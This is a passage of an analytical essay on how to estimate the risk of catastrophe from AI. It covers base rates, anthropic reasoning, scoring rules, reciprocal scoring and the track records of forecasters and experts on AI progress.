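The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior starts with a 50% chance that a threatening invention will kill everyone. That is extremely pessimistic, and Freitas-Groff suggests treating the results as an upper bound. But the third prior starts with a low risk, so a reader who chooses it can't claim to have learned from history that the risk is low.

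The formula also gives nearly the same estimate regardless of how bad the outcome is or how soon it must happen. No invention has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so the estimate for a catastrophe is the same as the estimate for extinction, although extinction must be less likely. The estimates for the first ten years after an invention run from 0.5% to 5.9%, almost the same as for fifty years, because there are no past events to distinguish near dangers from distant ones.

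We can avoid choosing a prior by asking which levels of risk the record rules out. If each of 7 inventions had carried a 48% chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving all of them. Seven safe inventions are good evidence only that the typical risk was below about 48%. With 81 safe inventions, the limit falls to about 5.5%. Both limits apply to AI only if it resembles the inventions on the list.

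### What does humanity's long survival show?

Humanity's survival so far provides a much longer record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years to limit the risk from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is:

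P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If the annual risk of human extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of our species lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, has survived for about two million years, which suggests a rate below 1 in 870,000 a year.

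The middle figure implies a risk of at most 0.11% a century. Unlike adding up known dangers, this method also covers natural threats that nobody has thought of. The result could be biased because only survivors can do the calculation, but accounting for this changed it little under plausible assumptions. It also fits the fossil record of other mammals.

The bound only covers risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Our ancestors survived 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes, but they never faced a nuclear war or a machine more intelligent than they were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was, by his estimate, more than four times their most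 cautious limit.

They conclude that technology probably poses a greater extinction risk than nature, and they caution against dismissing dangers such as artificial general intelligence. The bound is still useful for comparison. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is several times the probable limit for all natural causes combined over the same period.

### Is there any usable reference class?

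Narayanan and Kapoor reject using past events to set a starting probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that extinction from AI is "an event like no other", though they accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and a different set of records might change the answer by 20%. No country had left the euro by 2015, but forecasters could compare an exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from other treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less comparable to past events, and that the extinction of mammoths and past industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

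A good theory can sometimes make up for a missing reference class. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how rare large ones are and how much damage they would do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no comparable theory, so forecasters can give only their personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also argue that you can't tell who is good at judging very rare events from their track record on ordinary questions.

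They think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the numbers it relies on, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity. The range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 supports this view, since a government might reasonably ignore the first figure and take drastic action over the second.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, only vaguer ones. A politician who calls a risk "negligible" has an estimate in mind, but listeners may take the word to mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Forecasters also estimate the probability of other events that have few precedents. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the combined forecast on Metaculus that it would invade before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still ruling an invasion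 out.

The successful forecast of an invasion shows why numbers can help, but it isn't strong evidence about AI. Countries have invaded their neighbours many times, and forecasters could watch the troops gather. One success on such a question doesn't show that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction.

Numerical estimates can also expose contradictions, even if they are inaccurate. A sceptic might put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but say she would raise it to one in a thousand if hackers used AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. If she gives that event a 1% chance, her overall estimate must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her original figure. She would not have noticed the contradiction if she had only called the risk "very unlikely".

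### What is left for confident denials?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no reference class is usable, sceptics can't use failed alarms as evidence either. A past too unlike AI to justify a 5% estimate of extinction can't justify an estimate of zero. A reader commented under their essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

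Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this argument, saying that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a defensible rule for governments, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller, and a lack of proof that AI is dangerous doesn't show that it is safe.

Their own comparison of AI with electricity also relies on the past. That is reasonable for predicting adoption, because many new technologies have spread before, but it doesn't show that the risk of extinction is very low.

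Under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a sceptic using base rates would need about 5,000 threatening inventions without an extinction to bring the estimate below 0.01%, the level that *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes to Yann LeCun. Freitas-Groff's most generous count is 81. LeCun may still be right, but he would need to justify his figure mostly with arguments about how AI works.

Base rates don't support near-certainty of doom either. Among Freitas-Groff's main reference classes, only the one for megafauna that encountered humans suggests an extinction risk above 50%, and about half of those species survived.

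## What can a record without a catastrophe prove?

AI has caused no catastrophe so far, and each further year without one supports the view that none is coming. How much it supports that view depends on what the other side predicted. Someone who believes in a small yearly risk also expects most years to pass without a catastrophe, so one such year is only weak evidence against them.

### How much does a quiet year count?

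Suppose one person puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, on the first estimate and 0.9999^10, or 99.9%, on the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1 in favour of the lower estimate. A reader who thought the two estimates equally likely at the start of the decade should be about 52% confident in the lower one at the end.

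The number of quiet years needed to reach a likelihood ratio R is:

n = ln R / [ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₁)]

Here h₁ is the higher hazard and h₂ the lower one. For these two people, reaching a ratio of 10 takes about 230 years without a catastrophe, and that ratio is roughly as much evidence as one glance at the colleague's coat on its hook gave.

The table applies the same method to other pairs of views. The second and third rows use the tournament medians for extinction from AI by 2100 (3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters), spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022.

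| Worried view | Calmer view | Quiet period | Its chance on the worried view | Its chance on the calmer view | Ratio in favour of the calmer view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.01% a year | 10 years | 90.4% | 99.9% | 1.10 |
| 3% by 2100 | 0.38% by 2100 | 10 years | 99.61% | 99.95% | 1.003 |
| 3% by 2100 | 0.38% by 2100 | 78 years | 97% | 99.62% | 1.03 |
| 50% by a date now past | Almost no risk | Until that date | 50% | Almost 100% | 2 |
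| 99% by a date now past | Almost no risk | Until that date | 1% | Almost 100% | 100 |

Ten years without a catastrophe shift the odds that the AI experts' estimate is better than the superforecasters' by only about 0.3%. Even if humanity reaches 2100 safely, the shift will be less than 3%, which is too small to show which group had the better estimate.

These figures assume a constant hazard, but both groups expected most of the danger to come after 2030, which makes the early years even less informative. By their own forecasts for 2030, reaching that year without a catastrophe would shift the odds by about 0.02%.

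Jensen Huang's prediction that the world will not end by 2030 has the same problem. The expert panel's median probability of a catastrophe by then was only 1%, even with rapid AI progress. If the world is intact in 2030, he will have been right, but that outcome is only 1.01 times as likely under his 0% as under the panel's 1%.

Survival is much stronger evidence against confident predictions of doom with early deadlines. If someone gave a 50% chance of extinction by a date that has now passed, survival halves the odds that their view is correct. A reader who had thought the view 20% likely should lower that to about 11%. If the forecaster then picks a later date and gives 50% again, a second failure should lower it to about 6%. If the forecaster had given 99%, one failure would be nearly enough to dismiss the view.

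The forecaster may have been wrong only about the timing, though. Suppose the 50% came from two beliefs, that superhuman AI would arrive by that date and that it would probably be lethal. If no such AI arrived, the first belief was wrong, but the second is still untested. For the same reason, sceptics who say that superhuman AI would be safe can't cite those years as support.

A catastrophe would shift the odds between the two estimates far more than a decade without one. A catastrophe in any given year is 100 times more probable if the annual risk is 1% than if it is 0.01%, so it would multiply the odds in favour of the 1% estimate by 100. But even if the 1% estimate is exactly right, about nine decades in ten will pass without a catastrophe, and the evidence from each of those will slightly favour the 0.01% estimate.

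### Does it matter that nobody could record an extinction?

Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude in *Anthropic Shadow* that if we estimate risks from the frequency of past disasters, we will systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that would have left no observers.

In the paper's main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Histories with many eruptions nearly always end in extinction. Survivors will therefore find, on average, one eruption in every 11 periods of their past, and the true rate is 5.5 times the rate they see.

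In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion. The survivors know how many eruptions occurred and that life still exists. Life's survival strongly suggests that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so the survivors can use the observed rate without adjusting it.

We can check this with numbers. Suppose life has lasted 11 periods with one eruption, and we want to compare a true rate of 1 in 2 with a true rate of 1 in 11:

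- Survival alone favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1, because frequent eruptions would almost certainly have ended life by then.
- Once we take survival as given, finding exactly one eruption favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1.
- Together, they favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

The shadow argument covers only the second step. Thomas compares this to reading a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

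He argues more broadly that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even if we could not have had any other. He imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and could have seen it destroyed. She would treat the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence of low risk. People on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, so they should draw the same conclusion.

Selection sometimes causes errors. If a researcher looks for centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are weak evidence that the diet is healthy, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. But if he had picked the same people at random when they were young, their reaching 100 would be strong evidence. The record on AI is more like the second case, because people wrote down forecasts before anyone knew whether the next few years would be safe.

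If survival could never count against a prediction of extinction, someone could announce a 99% chance of extinction every January and never lose credibility. This seems a good reason to agree with Thomas that survival can count against such a prediction.

Thomas's argument also affects two results from earlier sections. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the safety case for particle colliders, they relied on how late the Earth formed instead of on its survival. They concluded, at 95% confidence, that events which wipe out whole regions of space happen in any one place at most once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas finds that the simpler method of using the Earth's survival is sound and gives a stricter limit of once every 4.5 billion years.

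The other result is the upper limit on natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from humanity's 200,000-year history. To model the selection problem, they assumed that early humans needed some time to become capable of science. If this happened through a single chance step, the correction raised their limits by no more than a factor of two, however slow the step was expected to be. This is because, if the risk were high, the few species to develop science would have done so unusually early and would have a short past, whereas ours is long. The correction becomes large only if science could hardly ever have arrived early, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks no correction is needed, because humans lasting long enough to develop science is itself evidence of low risk.

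The underlying theory is still in dispute. Two of the main rival rules are the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were picked at random from some group of observers, and the self-indication assumption, that you should favour theories that make your own existence more likely. A problem with the first is deciding which group to use. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, object that the second leads people to believe in hugely populated universes on very little evidence. They propose another rule and argue that its main conclusions don't depend on the choice of group, as long as the group is large enough.

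In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Toby Crisford argues that the shadow appears only if we choose the group in one specific way, and that it disappears under the self-indication assumption. A small example shows how little the choice of rule may matter. A world has one inhabitant a year and lasts at most three years. Its yearly chance of extinction is either 50% or 10%, and both are equally likely at the start. By the second year, the world has survived once. That lowers the probability of the higher hazard from 50% to 36% under both ordinary updating and the self-indication assumption, and to 40% under the self-sampling assumption, so survival is evidence of safety under all three.

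For AI, whether to count survival as evidence matters mainly when testing predictions of near-certain extinction by an early date. Survival is very weak evidence against modest estimates, since ten years without a catastrophe give a likelihood ratio of 1.003 if we count survival, compared with 1 if we ignore it. The problem is also much smaller for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because the survivors could record it.

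### The record of someone who always says no

Forecasters can also point to their own records, perhaps on many subjects besides AI. Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains how an excellent record can be worthless. He describes a security guard at a pillow shop who learns that every noise is the wind and stops checking for robbers. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but the owner could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Another character, a futurist whom a rock could also replace, dismisses every claim that a technology will change the world and ends up with the best Brier score of anyone.

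The guard says "no robbers" whether or not there are any. His answer is equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's mind, even though it is nearly always correct.

In Alexander's longest example, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts watch the lava for subtle signs of an eruption, while their rivals secretly consult a rock with "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. Each time an honest expert raises a false alarm, the queen punishes the expert and promotes the rivals. After five hundred years only the rivals are left, and then the volcano erupts.

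A good scoring rule would help the queen less than she might hope. Suppose the lava looks odd in ten years out of a thousand, and the eruption comes in one of those ten. An honest expert says 10% in the odd years and 0% in the rest. The rivals always say 0%. Until the eruption, the rivals have a perfect Brier score of 0 and the expert's is slightly worse. After the full thousand years, the expert leads with an average of 0.0009 against 0.001. That lead is very easy to miss on a scale where someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The volcano also has a 61% chance of staying quiet for any given five hundred years, so a queen who relies on scores will probably promote the wrong people.

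Several such experts can create a false consensus. Someone who is already 99.9% sure that a new danger is harmless might consult five experts, hear five reassurances and become 99.999% sure. If the experts all relied on the same rule of thumb, that person should still be only 99.9% sure.

Alexander invented these characters, so they don't show that real AI sceptics reason this way. Yann LeCun, for example, gives reasons that depend on how AI systems work. An uninformative answer can also be true, and usually is. But anyone who has always predicted that no AI disaster would happen has the same perfect record as the rock, so we can't tell from the record alone whether that person knows anything about the risk.

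A better test is whether a forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Tetlock and colleagues describe how such skill trades off against false alarms, with hypothetical figures based loosely on tournament results:

| Share of real threats caught | Harmless cases that set off an alarm: superforecaster | Harmless cases that set off an alarm: ordinary forecaster |
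|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Always predicting safety, as the rock does, avoids every false alarm but misses every threat. A forecaster who has raised many false alarms may still be skilled, and may have decided that missing a real disaster would be far worse than a false alarm. But someone who warns of everything has no more skill than the rock. We can't judge either side's skill without some real disasters to compare with the false alarms, and there have been no AI catastrophes.

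### Can scores expose someone who exaggerates rare risks?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good scores on ordinary questions are not a reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of AI risk, because a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare risks and still score almost perfectly. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million.

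Narayanan and Kapoor find that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that F and G answer different questions. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration.

Their figures are approximate because they follow only the powers of G's 1% floor and leave out constant factors. The full calculation compares two quantities:

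- G's average disadvantage per question, d. G does worse only on the 1% of questions whose true probability is below the floor. If we write the floor as e, so that e = 0.01, then d is about e²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score it is e³/3, or about 0.0000003.
- The variance of one forecast's score, V, which measures how much depends on luck. It is 1/4 under the logarithmic score and 7/180 under the Brier score.

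Since F and G answer different questions, each has separate luck. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the expected gap must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the gap, so the number of forecasts each must make is:

N = 1.645² × 2V / d²

That gives about 2 billion under the logarithmic score and 2 trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's first figure was therefore about twenty times too low, which strengthens their point.

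But the assumption that F and G answer different questions matters far more than the constants. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G then give identical answers to 99% of them, so luck on those questions cancels out exactly. We can replace 2V with the variance of the difference between their scores on one question, which is about e²/4 under the logarithmic score and e⁴/3 under the Brier score.

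| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | Recalculated, different questions | Same questions | Of these, questions with a true probability below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 2 billion | about 108,000 | about 1,080 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 2 trillion | about 81,000 | about 810 |

Using the same questions for F and G cuts the number needed by a factor of about 20,000 under the logarithmic score and more than 20 million under the Brier score. Only the questions in the last column distinguish F from G, so organisers who could identify such questions in advance would need only about a thousand.

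These smaller figures rely on a normal approximation, which is rough here because so few of the rare events happen. Among 1,080 questions with an average probability of 0.5%, we should expect only five or six events, and one more or fewer could change which forecaster scores better. A calculation that allows for such small counts gives about 140,000 questions under the logarithmic score and roughly 100,000 under the Brier score. Real forecasters also don't know the true probabilities, and differences in their errors on ordinary questions would easily hide a gap this small. The formula also assumes that events are independent, but a single crisis can make many unlikely things happen together.

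Checking calibration directly would be simpler than comparing scores. Suppose G says 1% on each of 300 independent questions where the true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of the events will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing no events would be only 5%, so we would have good reason to suspect that G's estimates are too high. Testing estimates of 0.01% the same way would require about 30,000 questions.

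Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody could detect the exaggeration is therefore too strong, but existing records still don't help much. The tournaments that identified superforecasters left out events thought to be less than 10% likely, so F and G would have given the same answer to nearly every question. Even a very long tournament would have produced little evidence for telling them apart. Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work for very rare events.

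Answers to a thousand well-chosen questions about bank failures or dam collapses could reveal a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but they would be weaker evidence about AI forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we would not believe a brilliant election forecaster who predicted, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

### The penalty for saying "almost never"

Scoring rules can heavily penalize too much confidence that an event won't happen. Suppose that on each question one forecaster gives the event a one-in-a-million chance and another gives it 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the first gains about 0.01 on the second each time the event doesn't happen and loses about 9.2 if it does. The first would need more than 900 questions where the event doesn't happen to make up for one where it does, or about 200 under the Brier score.

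Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this way of scoring forecasts encourages inflated estimates. They say a forecaster who is unsure how large a risk is has much more to lose by going too low, so it is rational to choose the higher end of the plausible range. This overstates the incentive, because the best expected score comes from stating the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

The mean can still be surprisingly high. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%, the mean is about 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. That forecaster does believe the event has about a 0.34% chance of happening, so the high mean isn't a bias.

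Forecasts of extinction can be graded only if extinction does not happen, because otherwise nobody would be alive to grade them. A forecast of 0% would therefore always get the best score, and a tournament that graded these forecasts in the usual way would reward confident denial, whatever the actual risk.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, avoids this problem because it does not depend on the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

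The method relies on forecasters expecting one another to look for the truth. In the team's example, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and win a prize only if their answers match. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and careful modelling gives 500 million. They could win by agreeing on any of these. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the careful work, the others can match that person only by doing it too.

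The team tested the method on questions that did have answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those who knew they would be graded on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by how many Covid deaths each would prevent. The team considers the ranking sound even in hindsight.

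Karger and colleagues admit that forecasters could still have reasons to hide their beliefs. For example, someone who thinks the others are too optimistic about pandemics would do best to copy their optimism. The team's answer is to recruit people with good records, who should expect little bias from one another. Forecasters might also ignore information that they think the other group lacks, but this is less likely in large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

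These safeguards are less convincing for AI. The example with three forecasters assumes that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer, but the AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after months of work. A good record on elections is also weak evidence that someone is unbiased about AI. If both groups share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for repeating it.

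Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommend using such methods alongside ordinary scores. They would also test how well people predict which explanations others will find insightful and which short-term questions others will think worth asking. This could help identify careful thinkers, but it would not show whose estimate of the risk is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that anyone who enters a similar tournament now can look up the medians from the last one. When there is little new evidence, the easiest way to predict what others will say is to adjust those medians slightly. Forecasts of AI risk could then converge even if nobody had learned anything new about the danger.

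## How accurate have forecasters and public figures been about AI?

Nobody can grade a forecast of AI catastrophe yet, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also predicted test scores, scientific results and the spread of new products, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Their records show how well they understood the pace of AI progress. That pace affects the risk of catastrophe, but someone who predicts it well can still misjudge the risk.

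### The 2022 tournament

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions to resolve from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the third percentile of the tournament.

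Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
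| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models led to all four, so a forecaster who didn't foresee them would have been wrong on all four for the same reason. If the four results always occurred together, the ratio would be only about 3.7 to 1.

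The experts may not have understood their subject better, either. Experts on climate technology also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and were wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect more from their own field, which improves their scores only when the field moves quickly.

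*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes two other forecasting contests, which the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised, starting in 2021. Professional forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests both times, and experts underestimated it even more. In the first contest, the forecasters expected the best score on the MATH test to be about 13% by mid-2022, but a model reached 50%.

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting that nothing will change, and predicting that the current trend will continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, analysed its own AI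 questions and found that its combined forecasts also beat naive baselines.

Trends have been a good guide to AI in at least one other case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI models' forecasting scores and estimated that the models could match expert humans in about a year. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* now finds several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But trends can also break, as they did on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, where scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024 before OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% that December.

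### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

We can conclude that people who expected too little AI progress also put the risk too low only if their low estimates rested mainly on the expectation of slow progress.

A risk estimate combines the chance that dangerous AI arrives by some date with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of arrival at 20% and the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 1%, for a total risk of 0.2%. If fast progress leads her to raise the chance of arrival to 100%, her total is still only 1%.

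When the tournament's superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose only about fourfold, to 1%. Their mistakes about AI progress are therefore a reason to raise their estimate, but not to adopt the experts' view of what AGI would do.

Faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards, and the expert panel of 2026 thought it increased the risk. But AI may be improving fastest at things that give it little power over people. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract work such as mathematics and coding. Coding skill is enough for a cyberattack, but taking control of a country would require much more.

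The near-zero correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk support the same conclusion, but the organisers could have missed a modest link because there were only 38 questions, and only some were about AI.

### The expert panel's revisions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer some questions more than once, provides more recent evidence. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

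According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap between the two groups narrowed by about half in nine months. The public's average hardly moved.

A single upward revision is a normal response to surprising news, but a long run of them would be a warning sign, because forecasters who can tell that they will raise their estimate next year should raise it now. AI researchers have revised in the same direction. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues find similar shifts in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, but note that the field has few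 resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

The panel may still have been too cautious in 2026. The research organisation METR measures the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that the best AI model can complete 80% of the time. This figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the figure had risen by more than 80% of the increase that the experts expected by the end of the year.

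### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September that year, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The estimates varied widely, and a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030.

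Many of the doubters argued that these problems required deep new concepts, which current AI could not produce. One expert cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January of that year that his company might solve one within a year or 18 months.

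The optimists were right about AI in mathematics. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September 2026, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, though a rival company found the solution first. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

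Forecasters whom these proofs surprised may still get good official scores. Under the panel's question, a problem counts as solved only once the Clay institute has accepted the solution. According to MathWorld's summary of Clay's rules, that can't happen until at least two years after publication. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and a forecast of 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the proofs counted, the same forecast would score 0.81.

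Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, noticed the rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. The 2030 figure is about twice the panel's median. His 2027 forecast will score almost perfectly, mainly because of the rule rather than anything about AI. Even the 2030 question could resolve as "no", because Clay took seven years after publication to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem it has declared solved so far.

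### Forecasts over decades

Predictions of AI catastrophe often concern events decades away, and hardly anyone has graded forecasts over such long periods. Tetlock and colleagues graded predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, in which countries borders would change or a region would break away.

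Specialists on nuclear proliferation clearly beat the generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When they thought a country more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so they had not simply raised more alarms. They also beat the rule of always predicting no change over 10 and 25 years. On borders, however, the specialists did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew about two and a half times faster as the forecasts reached further ahead.

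Forecasts over decades can therefore contain useful information, at least on some subjects, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. It is hard to know whether AI is more like proliferation, where specialists could follow weapons programmes for years, or like borders, where specialist knowledge didn't help.

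The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave an average of 11% within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same estimate, 40% and 42%. The specialists' better record is therefore no reason to choose a lower long-run figure, and the same caution applies to catastrophic risks in general.

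Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed.

Forecasters have often put human-level AI about two decades away, regardless of when they were writing. This suggests that many of their dates contained little information. If people had been learning when human-level AI would come, their forecasts should have settled on particular years, and the remaining wait should have shortened. Two decades is soon enough to interest an audience, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

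For decades, people tended to predict human-level AI too early, but since 2021 forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on specific tests. Both can be true because a model can pass a difficult exam and still be unable to do most jobs. The recent forecasts had precise outcomes and near deadlines, so they are better evidence of whether people understand today's AI, but they are weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. In 2023, AI researchers' median forecast for human-level AI was 2047, which was 24 years away and so within Armstrong and Sotala's suspicious range.

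### Public figures who expected less from AI

Public figures choose what to predict and often grade their own predictions. A fairer method is to list their claims with their dates, ask what an informed rival would have said at the time, and count only the claims that the rival would have disputed.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions with dates attached and promised to review them every year until 2050, which makes his record unusually easy to check. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

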